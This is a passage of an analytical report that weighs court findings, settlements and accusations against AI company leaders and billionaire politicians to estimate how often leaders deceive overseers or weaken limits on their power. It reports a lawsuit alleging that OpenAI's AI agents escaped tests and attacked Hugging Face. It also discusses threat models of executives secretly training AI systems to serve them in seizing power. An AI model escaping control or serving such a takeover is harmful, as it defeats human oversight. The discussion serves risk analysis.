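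Employees and investors therefore could not check the accusation. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and two days later the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and the staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair.

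Altman's return shows that employees and investors wanted him back, but it is weak evidence of whether the directors were right about his candor. Most employees who signed the letter could not have known what he had told the board. Many also had a financial reason to sign, because they had been about to sell shares at a high valuation.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers found that the old board and Altman had lost trust in each other. They concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, the company's finances or its statements to investors. Altman then rejoined the board.

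OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't judge the evidence behind it. Toner said on a podcast that May that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Taylor replied by pointing to the review's conclusions, but the finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal does not establish that he told the truth.

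### Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit by Elon Musk later put some of the directors' concerns before a court. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had broken an agreement to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. A win for Musk could have forced OpenAI to pay about $150 billion and remove its leaders, according to CNA.

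The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. In a video deposition, a lawyer asked Murati whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time, then said, "Not always." She also testified that he had undermined her work and set other executives against one another. Dupré reports that Murati said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board.

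Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader. Toner and McCauley said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. While questioning Altman, Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others.

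Other witnesses defended Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Trial documents showed that Altman had investments worth billions of dollars in companies that worked with OpenAI, but Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about these conflicts and had sent the board a list of them. Altman said he generally stepped aside from decisions in which he might have a conflict. He denied misleading people in business and told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

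Nearly all of these witnesses had something to gain or lose. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute. Achiam works for OpenAI. Taylor chairs its board, which he joined only after the dismissal, so he could not say what Altman had told the earlier directors. Murati's account of the safety board is the most useful accusation because it is specific enough to check, since OpenAI's lawyers would know whether they had given that advice.

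After less than two hours, all nine jurors agreed on May 18 that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not decide who was telling the truth. The cut-off dates for his three claims were in August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022 (IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The verdict form required the jurors to stop if they found the claims too late (Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, 2026), so they never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. They also didn't reach OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026).

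The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict as her own. She said so much evidence supported it that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the outcome a technicality and promised to appeal. A higher court would review her ruling, not the jury's vote, which technically has "no standing" on appeal, according to a law professor quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

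Musk could not appeal immediately because his antitrust claims in the same case were still open. He asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Several months later, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq. She had also expressed doubt about the antitrust claims, given the fierce competition in AI, and appointed a mediator. Some headlines about an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refer to a different case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

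### Elon Musk, Tesla and Twitter

Musk has faced accusations as well as made them. In August 2018 he posted on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla, the carmaker he runs, private at $420 a share, with "funding secured". The SEC sued him for securities fraud that September, and he settled within days without admitting or denying its claims. He and Tesla each paid $20 million, and he stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years. Investors later sued too, and before the trial a judge ruled that the posts were false and that Musk had been reckless. Musk testified that he had believed Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund would provide the money. In February 2023 the jury found him not liable.

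The same posts led to a settlement, a judge's finding of recklessness and a verdict for the defendant. These outcomes are compatible because a plaintiff has to prove several things and can fail on any of them. But a researcher would record one fraud if they counted settlements and none if they counted only verdicts.

A second set of cases concerns Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. The SEC alleged that he disclosed his growing stake 11 days late and saved an estimated $150 million by buying more shares before the price rose. Musk said the delay was inadvertent. A trust in his name agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July 2026 despite "significant misgivings", and asked why the SEC had dropped its demand that he give up the alleged gains (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Judge Approves SEC Settlement With Elon Musk Over Twitter Share Disclosure*). She left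 it to voters to decide whether the outcome was fair (Washenko, 2026, *Judge approves $1.5 million SEC-Musk settlement over Twitter investment*).

On May 13, 2022, after agreeing to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, Elon Musk posted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" while he waited for details about fake accounts. Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day. Shareholders sued, and in March 2026 a jury found that this post and another on May 17 had misled investors. The jury rejected the claim that Musk had carried out a wider scheme to defraud them.

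Judge Charles Breyer wrote in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026) that the deal had not been on hold and that Musk had known about Twitter's fake accounts before he made his offer. He upheld the verdict on the first post and rejected Musk's challenge to the finding of intent. He set aside the verdict on the second post because the investors' expert had not given an opinion that the post kept the share price down. That ruling concerned whether the post had caused a loss, not whether it was true.

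Musk's lawyers filed their appeal brief on November 23, 2026. They argue that the investors did not prove that his statements caused their losses, and that the court should not have let them sue as a group. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Asks 9th Circuit To Overturn $2.6 Billion Twitter Verdict* (2026), the investors' lawyer estimates the damages at $2.6 billion, but no court has ordered Musk to pay that amount. The verdict is still a court finding about a leader's own statements to investors, which makes it much stronger evidence than an accusation from a former colleague. It would lose most of its weight as evidence if Musk won on the facts, and less if he won on the rules for group suits.

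### Findings and settlements involving the other companies

Many other entries on the checklist concern companies, and the leader's own part in them is harder to establish. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Facebook had deceived users about their control over personal data, in breach of a 2012 order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion without admitting or denying the claims. The new order required Mark Zuckerberg to certify regularly that the company was complying, and a false certification could bring criminal penalties. He said Facebook would make major changes to how it built products. The FTC did not name him as a defendant, and two of its five commissioners objected to the settlement, partly because it protected executives whose role the FTC had not fully investigated.

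On the same day, the SEC announced that Facebook would pay $100 million to settle claims about its statements to investors. According to the SEC, Facebook learned that users' data had been misused but continued for about two years to describe such misuse as only a possibility. Facebook again neither admitted nor denied the claims. This case is closer to securities fraud than the FTC's case, which had a much larger penalty, so the size of a penalty is a poor guide to a case's relevance.

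Google has lost major cases under its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in internet search, and Google appealed. Keeping a monopoly does not require deceiving anyone, so the ruling is weak evidence about Pichai's honesty. A more relevant ruling came in 2023, when the judge in a lawsuit by the game developer Epic Games found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages that it had a duty to keep as evidence. Google argued that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve them.

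A judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic had also broken the law by copying pirated books to build a permanent library, but that training AI models on books was lawful. Anthropic agreed that September to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. The case concerns copyright and includes no finding that Dario Amodei deceived investors or his board.

American courts and regulators have much less reason to examine Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI or Eddie Wu of Alibaba. Alibaba agreed in 2024 to pay $433.5 million to settle an American class action, but the disputed statements were made before Wu became chief executive.

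### Changed promises and late disclosures

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if less careful developers continued.

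Changing a promise is not in itself fraud. A promise is deceptive if its makers don't intend to keep it, or if they secretly abandon it while others still rely on it. Anthropic announced the change, and its original policy had allowed for amendments, so the likelihood ratio for investor fraud is close to 1. But the change is good evidence of how far outsiders can rely on an AI company's voluntary commitments when keeping them becomes expensive.

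Late disclosure can be more serious because other people may suffer while they wait to be told. One example is OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about a breach involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. To weigh the delay as evidence about Altman, one would need to know when he learned of the breach and whether he chose to wait. Companies often take time to work out what happened, and staff may keep bad news from the chief executive.

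California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made broader allegations in a suit filed on November 16, 2026. He claims that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled while it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped. In July, such agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent report, and had notified the affected organizations. No court has tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

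Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT's safety in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Eight more states filed suits on October 14. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, alleging that they had deceived consumers (Brewer, 2026, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). OpenAI denied that its products were connected to the allegations in Florida, and says it has added protections for young users. Eleven states have now sued, but their suits overlap heavily.

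The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive acts. It sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency did not say whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the inquiry (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Because the inquiry covers several companies, it does little to distinguish one leader from another.

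The table sorts the main matters by status.

| AI company leader | Matter | Type of evidence | Status in late 2026 | Concerns the leader's own honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Dismissal in 2023 | Board action | Reversed within days | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Musk v. OpenAI | Sworn testimony | Claims too late; merits undecided | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Florida and Texas suits | Allegation | Untested in court | Partly |
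| Elon Musk | Tesla posts, 2018 | Settlement and court finding | Settled with SEC; not liable to investors | Yes |
| Elon Musk | Twitter stake, 2022 | Late disclosure | Settled by his trust | Yes |
| Elon Musk | "On hold" post, 2022 | Court finding | Under appeal | Yes |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook users' data | Settlements | Settled in 2019 | Not directly |
| Sundar Pichai | Search monopoly | Court finding | Google appealed | No |
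| Dario Amodei | Pirated books | Court finding and settlement | Settled in 2025 | No |
| Dario Amodei | Pledge to pause | Changed commitment | Changed openly | Not directly |

### Lawsuits and scrutiny

A hostile lawsuit produces accusations even against honest people. Suppose an honest leader has worked closely with 100 people, and five of them came away believing that he had lied to them. An opponent's lawyers can find those five and call them as witnesses, while most of the other 95 will not testify. The number of critics in court therefore depends partly on how many colleagues a leader has had and how much the opponent can spend.

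An accusation that fails in court is not necessarily baseless. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). But when OpenAI then asked for $1 million in legal fees, the judge refused because the claims had not been objectively specious (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). OpenAI has in turn accused Musk and xAI of unfair competition, which they deny.

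Public attention also distorts comparisons between leaders. Suppose an honest leader is involved in 100 disputes that could make him look dishonest, and a dishonest leader in 200. If each dispute has a 3% chance of becoming public for a famous leader and a 0.1% chance for an obscure one, a famous honest leader would have an average of 3 public disputes, and an obscure dishonest leader 0.2.

| | Chance of at least one public story if honest | If dishonest | Likelihood ratio of a story | Likelihood ratio of no story |
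|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous leader | 95.2% | 99.8% | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Obscure leader | 9.5% | 18.1% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A single unflattering story about a famous leader is almost no evidence against them, because nearly everyone in that position has one. The number and seriousness of the stories matter more. A single story about a little-known leader is more informative, but a clean record is less so, because fewer people have looked for misconduct. Altman and Musk have faced weeks of testimony and the release of their private messages, while Liang and Yang have not. The shorter list of known complaints against Liang and Yang is therefore a poor reason to trust them more.

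### A worked update

Consider an invented leader who controls the votes at a large listed AI company. The earlier calculation gave such a leader a 13% chance of beginning a material deception of investors within five years, or odds of 13 to 87. A competitor then sues, and three former colleagues testify that the leader lied to them. Suppose this would happen to 40% of leaders who will deceive investors and to 16% of those who won't. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, and

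(13/87) × 2.5 ≈ 0.37

which is a probability of about 27%. Of 100 such leaders, about 5 of the 13 future deceivers and 14 of the 87 others would face this testimony. Even among leaders whose colleagues call them liars under oath, then, most would not go on to deceive investors.

The result depends on how independent the three witnesses are. If they describe the same few events, or formed their opinions by talking to one another, they should count as little more than one witness. This is a concern in Altman's case because Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that many of the screenshots in his memo to the directors came from Murati.

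| Assumption about the testimony | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the update |
|---|---|---|
| A rich opponent could find such witnesses against 60% of future deceivers and 40% of others | 1.5 | 18% |
| The three witnesses count as one | 2.5 | 27% |
| The second and third each add a little (1.2) | 3.6 | 35% |
| All three are fully independent | 15.6 | 70% |

The 70% figure is almost certainly a mistake, since former colleagues at the same company are never fully independent. Evidence in the leader's favor should count too. If colleagues would defend 90% of honest leaders and 75% of deceptive ones, their defense has a likelihood ratio of 0.83 for deception and lowers the estimate from 27% to about 24%. If the company also drops a safety pledge openly, the estimate should barely change.

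These likelihood ratios are guesses, because nobody has measured how often colleagues accuse honest chief executives of lying. *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) provides the closest evidence, using leaked data from Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. Companies whose chief executive or finance chief had used the site were more than twice as likely to engage in misconduct. This suggests dishonesty in private life has a likelihood ratio of roughly 2 for misconduct at work, in line with the lower figures in the table. But the study used records of what executives did, whereas a court often has only the word of people who fell out with the executive.

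## Counting business owners who gained state power

The rates so far cover people who deceive investors or lose their jobs, neither of which gives anyone power over a state. The nearest evidence on gaining that power comes from business owners who went into politics. Most of them never came close to ruling a country, so a fair count has to start with every owner who sought office.

### Billionaires in office

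Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, in *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), traced the political careers of the 2,072 people on the 2017 Forbes list of billionaires through the end of 2020. They counted formal positions, such as president, minister, legislator, mayor or ambassador, including any that a billionaire sought but did not get. They left out donations and advisory roles, as well as 37 people who had served in politics before they became rich. By this definition, 242 of the 2,072 (11.7%) were politicians, of whom 234 held office.

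Nearly half of the 242 were in China, where 116 of 319 billionaires qualified. Almost all of those 116 sat in assemblies that mostly approve what Communist Party leaders have already decided. Excluding mainland China, the rate is 7.2% (126 of 1,753). The rate in the United States is 3.7%.

About 29% of billionaires in autocracies had sought or held office, compared with about 5% in democracies. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies enter politics to protect their wealth and show loyalty to the ruler. Those in democracies can usually get what they want through donations, media and personal contacts. If so, the high rate in autocracies mostly reflects how vulnerable rich people are there, and is weak evidence of how many of them want to rule.

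Outside China, direct election was the most common route, accounting for 56% of the offices. Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80%. That figure overstates how much wealth helps a candidate, because billionaires can choose when and where to run, and each re-election counts as another win.

Counting informal roles, such as seats on advisory commissions, would add at least 89 people and raise the overall rate above 15%. Elon Musk would be hard to classify. According to Good Authority, Donald Trump chose him to co-lead the Department of Government Efficiency, which was not a cabinet department despite its name.

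### What their companies gain

Szakonyi (2020), in *Politics for Profit*, estimates that roughly a third of the world's members of parliament come directly from the private sector. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (Szakonyi 2018) examines whether companies benefit when their directors win office, using data on 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. It compares firms whose directors narrowly won with those whose directors narrowly lost. These firms should be much alike, so any later difference probably comes from holding the seat. Winning raised a firm's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term.

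*Big Business Owners in Politics* (Bunkanwanicha and Wiwattanakantang, 2009) reports a similar pattern in Thailand. Owners who relied on government concessions were more likely to seek top office, and the market value of their companies rose sharply once they held it. These studies are good evidence that holding office greatly benefits an owner's business where institutions are weak. They do not show how often owners break the law to get that benefit, since some of it could come from easier access to officials.

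Krcmaric and colleagues name eight billionaires who became president or prime minister. Four of them, Silvio Berlusconi, Thaksin Shinawatra, Bidzina Ivanishvili and Andrej Babiš, are the usual examples of tycoons in power.

### Silvio Berlusconi

Berlusconi used his companies to build his party, Forza Italia. He owned Italy's three main private television channels, and staff from Publitalia, which sold the channels' advertising, set up the party within months. It won the election of March 1994. The channels' light entertainment may also have helped. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that the party did almost one percentage point better in places that had received the channels early.

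Prosecutors were already investigating Silvio Berlusconi's business group when he entered Italian politics. His first government fell before the end of 1994, but he governed again from 2001 to 2006 and from 2008 to 2011. In those years parliament weakened the law on false accounting, shortened the time limits for prosecuting many crimes, and twice gave the holders of the highest offices immunity from trial. Another law let him keep all three of his television channels on the air. In 2002 he publicly attacked three presenters at the state broadcaster, which soon dropped their programs. *Market-Based Lobbying* (DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues, 2016) estimated that companies hoping for favorable treatment spent about €1 billion more on advertising on his channels while he governed.

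Several institutions limited Berlusconi's power. The Constitutional Court struck down both immunity laws, in 2004 and 2009. The president refused to sign the first version of the broadcasting law. Voters voted him out in 2006, and he resigned in 2011 as Italy's borrowing costs rose sharply. In 2013 Italy's highest court upheld his conviction for tax fraud, and the Senate expelled him. He won a Senate seat again in 2022.

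### Thaksin Shinawatra

Thaksin made his fortune in telecommunications, a business that depended on state concessions, and was Thailand's richest man in the 1990s. He had served as foreign minister and deputy prime minister before he founded his own party, Thai Rak Thai, which won landslides in 2001 and 2005, according to the World Populism Dataset's *Case notes*. He paid for much of the party with his own money. His company, Shin Corporation, had bought control of a television station, iTV, which dismissed more than 20 journalists after they complained of interference in its election coverage. But he also won votes with his policies, including universal health insurance and cheap loans to villages.

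Shortly before Thailand's 2001 election, an anticorruption commission found that Thaksin Shinawatra had hidden shares by registering them in the names of other people, including his household staff. After he became prime minister, the Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven. Critics accused him of filling supposedly independent bodies with his allies, and Shin Corporation, the company he founded, sued a media activist who said it had profited from his government.

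The army removed him in a coup in September 2006, and a court dissolved his party the next year. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that he had abused his power to benefit Shin Corporation and confiscated about $1.4 billion. A body that the coup leaders had set up prepared the case.

Thaksin returned from exile in 2023. Courts had sentenced him to eight years in prison for abusing his office and for conflicts of interest, but the king reduced this to one year. He spent six months of it in a hospital. The Supreme Court ruled in September 2025 that this did not count, and he then spent about eight months in prison before his release in May 2026 (The Straits Times, *Thailand’s former PM Thaksin Shinawatra released from prison*, 2026). A royal pardon ended his parole in June (Saksornchai, *Former Thai PM freed early from parole after receiving royal pardon*, 2026), but he still faced a tax claim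 (South China Morning Post, *Thailand’s Thaksin officially free but faces new multimillion tax battle*, 2026). In 2026, his current party had its worst election result but joined the governing coalition.

### Bidzina Ivanishvili

Ivanishvili contributed mainly money to Georgian Dream, the coalition he built, which defeated the ruling party in the 2012 parliamentary election. He had grown rich in Russia, mostly from banking and metals, and his fortune equaled more than a third of Georgia's yearly output. His businesses also supplied two future prime ministers, both former employees of his Cartu group.

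Unlike Berlusconi's, Bidzina Ivanishvili's known legal trouble began after he entered politics. When he announced his political plans in 2011, the government took away his Georgian citizenship, and a court later fined him tens of millions of dollars over party funding. These actions came from a government he was trying to replace, so they are weak evidence of wrongdoing.

Ivanishvili resigned after 13 months as prime minister. He now holds no state office, but he is Georgian Dream's honorary chairman, and his critics say he controls the government. Since late 2024, the authorities have responded to almost daily protests with mass arrests and fines, and have passed laws against independent media and nongovernmental organizations, according to Arab News' *Georgia’s top court hears lawsuit to ban main opposition parties*. The protests began when the government halted talks on joining the European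 Union.

In October 2026 the Constitutional Court began hearing Georgian Dream's request to ban five opposition parties. The parties won almost 39% of the vote in 2024 by the official count (Європейська правда, *Як влада Грузії взялася за остаточну заборону опозиції*, 2026). Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze argues that whether a party can operate should depend on its policies, not its support. Many observers consider the court loyal to Georgian Dream (Civil Georgia, *Ruling Party Appeals to Constitutional Court to Ban Three Major Opposition Forces*, 2025), but one judge resigned rather than hear the case. The court set its final hearing for December 15, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik Грузия (*Запрет пяти оппозиционных партий в Грузии*, 2026).

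Little has limited Ivanishvili so far. The United States imposed sanctions on him in December 2024, and the European Parliament called for sanctions on Georgia's leaders if the court bans the parties.

### Andrej Babiš

Babiš built Agrofert, a Czech food and chemicals group that employs 29,000 people, according to ČT24's *Agrofert po konci Babiše ve vládě dostanou jeho děti, píší Seznam Zprávy*. He funded his party, ANO, himself, and several Agrofert managers became leading members. Agrofert bought two national newspapers a few months before the 2013 election, in which ANO came second. Babiš became finance minister in 2014 and prime minister in 2017.

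His main legal problem dates from before he took office. Prosecutors accuse him of helping to disguise the ownership of a farm in 2008 so that it could get a €2 million European subsidy meant for small businesses. He denies this. Judges acquitted him twice, but an appeals court overturned the second acquittal in June 2025. Because he was re-elected to parliament that October, the trial could continue only with parliament's consent.

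In 2019, just after the police recommended charging him, he replaced the justice minister, and about 250,000 people protested in Prague. The prosecution service was still independent enough to reopen the case that year after a local prosecutor had dropped it.

The dispute over Agrofert's subsidies has lasted longer. Auditors found that the company had wrongly received at least €208 million, according to *Чешкият премиер популист явно пак ще точи евросубсидии с бизнес империята си*, which draws on Politico. A 2017 law made Babiš put the company into trusts, but he remained the beneficiary, according to Boursorama's *Homme d'affaires ou politicien ?* (2026). A later amendment required him to give up his media holdings.

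Babiš lost the 2021 election and left office. He won again in 2025, and the president agreed to appoint him only if he first announced how he would resolve the conflict of interest. In February 2026 he transferred Agrofert's shares to a new trust, which his children will reportedly manage when he leaves government. In a statement quoted in Brno Daily's *Agrofert Is Not Currently Receiving Any Subsidies, Says Babis* (2026), he insists that he will never get the shares back or profit from them. The European Commission wrote in October that he still had a conflict of interest, according to Novinky's *Babiš je ve střetu zájmů, potvrdila Evropská komise* (2026).

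### Owners who left office normally

These four are famous partly because of the trouble they caused, so they are a poor sample on their own, as are Enron and Theranos. Sebastián Piñera, a billionaire investor, was president of Chile from 2010 to 2014 and from 2018 to 2022, and left on schedule both times. During mass protests in 2019, he agreed to a process for replacing the constitution. Mauricio Macri, from a wealthy industrial family, became president of Argentina in 2015, lost re-election in 2019, and handed over power.

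Both men still faced accusations of protecting family businesses. Documents leaked in 2021 showed that when Piñera's family sold a mine in 2010, during his first term, part of the price depended on the government not protecting the surrounding area. He denied wrongdoing. The lower house impeached him, but the Senate did not remove him. Macri's government accepted a debt settlement with his family's former postal company. A prosecutor said the deal would cancel nearly all of the company's debt, and the government withdrew it after an outcry.

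Conflicts of interest are therefore common even among owners who respect elections. All six leaders first won power through lawful elections, and they differ most in whether they weakened the limits on their power.

| Leader | Used office to protect a business | Weakened the limits on his own power |
|---|---|---|
| Silvio Berlusconi | Yes, through laws that helped his channels and his defense in court | Tried, but courts blocked the main attempts |
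| Thaksin Shinawatra | Yes, according to a court that ruled after the coup | Yes, before the army removed him |
| Bidzina Ivanishvili | Alleged, over a 2024 tax exemption for offshore assets | Yes, through the party he founded |
| Andrej Babiš | Conflict of interest, according to the European Commission | Some decline in his first term, since reversed |
| Sebastián Piñera | Alleged; the Senate did not remove him | No |
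| Mauricio Macri | Alleged; the government withdrew the deal | No |

### What the democracy indexes show

The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden, measures how free elections are and how much courts, parliament and the law restrain a government. Its Liberal Democracy Index is a reasonable test of whether a leader has weakened those restraints. But the index relies heavily on experts' ratings, which a leader's reputation could influence, and it scores countries rather than individual leaders.

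Georgia is the clearest case. V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds elections without the freedoms needed to make them fair. According to The Messenger's *V-Dem Report Classifies Georgia as 'Electoral Autocracy'* (2026), Georgia's democratic progress ended around 2016, and its decline became much sharper between 2023 and 2025.

Thailand is harder to judge because the army did more damage than Thaksin. Freedom House, an American group that also rates countries, lowered Thailand from "Free" to "Partly Free" for 2005, the year before the coup, so some of the decline came under his government. *Appraising Democratic Consolidation in Thailand under Thaksin's Thai Rak Thai Government* (2006) argued before the coup that democracy had grown structurally weaker since 2001. Slater (2025), in *Polishing Off Populism in Authoritarian Thailand*, agrees that Thaksin was at the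 center of the early decline but thinks far worse forces undermine Thai democracy now.

V-Dem's 2022 report listed the Czech Republic among six European Union members where democracy was declining, just after Babiš's first term as prime minister. The country has since recovered, and V-Dem's latest report classes it as a liberal democracy, according to bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. V-Dem's latest report covers only the first weeks of Babiš's return to office, so it can't show how he will govern this time.

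Italy remained a liberal democracy throughout Berlusconi's governments. According to Democracy Without Borders, V-Dem counts it among ten countries that newly showed democratic decline in 2025, 14 years after he left office.

### The rate and the size of the sample

The eight billionaires whom Krcmaric and colleagues name offer a slightly fairer sample than the four famous cases. They are those four, Piñera, Najib Mikati of Lebanon, Donald Trump, and Hamad bin Jassim al Thani of Qatar. Macri is not among them, and adding him because he left office normally would bias the count. Al Thani is not a useful test because he belongs to the ruling family of a monarchy where the prime minister does not depend on elections, and excluding him leaves seven.

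Mikati gave way to a successor in February 2025. V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the United States lost its long-held status as a liberal democracy in 2025, the year Trump returned to office. Counting him with Thaksin and Ivanishvili gives three of seven, or 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 82%. The count also depends on the definition:

| What counts as weakening the limits on one's power | Leaders | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
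|---|---|---|---|
| A governing party asks a court to ban its main rivals | 1 of 7 | 14% | 0.4% to 58% |
| A democracy index falls clearly while the leader or his party governs | 3 of 7 | 43% | 10% to 82% |
| The same, plus failed attempts and declines later reversed | 5 of 7 | 71% | 29% to 96% |

At most, the evidence shows that it isn't extremely rare for business owners who come to lead a government to weaken the limits on their power. It can't show that they are worse than other leaders. V-Dem found that 44 of 179 countries, about 25%, were becoming less democratic in 2025, most of them under leaders who had never run a large company. The 25% covers one year, while the 43% for business owners covers whole careers, so the 43% should be higher even if business owners were no worse.

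The rate is also tiny among all billionaires, at three of 2,072, or about 0.14%. This is mainly because only eight of them are known to have led a government. Whichever figure might apply to AI company leaders, gaining power is much rarer than abuse among those who gain it.

Even the count of three could change as careers continue. A researcher who checked Georgia in 2014 would have recorded Ivanishvili as a billionaire who won an election, governed for a year and left office voluntarily.

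## Whether a rate of fraud says anything about a seizure of power

Seven business owners who led governments are too few to show how likely an AI company leader is to seize power. Researchers have counted hundreds of frauds, but a fraud rate could help estimate that likelihood only if there is some connection between deceiving investors and taking control of a state.

### The argument for transfer

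The case for a connection has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Some leaders deceive the people who oversee them when they expect to gain and to get away with it.
2. A leader who seized power would need the same willingness.
3. A substantial fraud rate therefore means that the willingness to seize power is not rare.

The first premise is mostly sound. Juries have convicted Ebbers, Holmes and Bankman-Fried of deceiving investors, and the earlier calculation gave an AI company leader roughly a 10% chance of starting to deceive investors within five years. But few of the executives Soltes interviewed described weighing the gain against the risk of getting caught. The 10% also depends on circumstances such as missed targets and weak boards, so it isn't the share of leaders who are dishonest by nature. Some people who lied under pressure would have stayed honest at a company that was doing well.

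The second premise is only partly true. The chief executive in the AI Futures Project scenario has to deceive nearly everyone who oversees him. He keeps the training secret from most of his staff, and the government committee that later takes charge of the company's AI doesn't know that the systems already serve him. But he must also be willing to override an elected government and rule people who never agreed to it. Many executives who would mislead an investor might refuse to do that. Deceit also isn't always necessary. The AI Futures Project also describes a chief executive who writes his authority into the rules for training an AI system. The employees who notice are loyal to him or feel unable to stop him.

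A fraud rate helps to estimate how many leaders would deceive their overseers, but a conclusion about how many would seize power doesn't follow from it. Similarly, the share of drivers who speed is a poor guide to the share who would rob a bank, even though nearly every bank robber with a getaway car is willing to speed.

### Objections and replies

Fraud often begins as a small lie to avoid failure. The software chief executive who booked $30 million of profit early never intended to be $276 million short two years later. A seizure of power could also begin with a step that looks defensive, although a coup seems to need a plan. The fictional chief executive orders the secret training because he fears that the government will push him aside, and only later decides how to use it.

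Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, expects company leaders to increase their own power gradually. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he gave the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, accusing Elon Musk of altering its instructions to promote political views that Musk liked. But owners can generally choose what their products promote, and doing so is very far from taking over a state.

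An accounting fraud also has to keep growing, but a leader who has secretly trained an AI system is under no similar pressure to use it, except perhaps from fear of exposure. The AI Futures Project suggests that a chief executive with earlier lies or crimes to hide may want to get rid of rival companies' AI systems before those systems uncover the wrongdoing. Fraud would then be a motive for seizing power as well as a sign of character. The idea is plausible, and Berlusconi entered politics when prosecutors were already investigating his business group. But one fictional leader and one real one can't show how often fear of exposure leads people to seek power.

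A seizure of power also takes far more ambition than fraud and a willingness to accept far greater harm. Investors lose money in a fraud, whereas a coup could strip millions of people of their political rights and kill some of them. The usual reply is that the leader may not see the seizure as harmful. The fictional chief executive wants to cure cancer and fix climate change, and thinks the government lacks the vision to use AI well. 80,000 Hours considers it possible, though perhaps not likely, that someone would take power reluctantly to stop a race to build unsafe AI. Such motives make a seizure of power easier to imagine, but they weaken the argument that fraud rates carry over to it, because a leader who has them might never cheat an investor.

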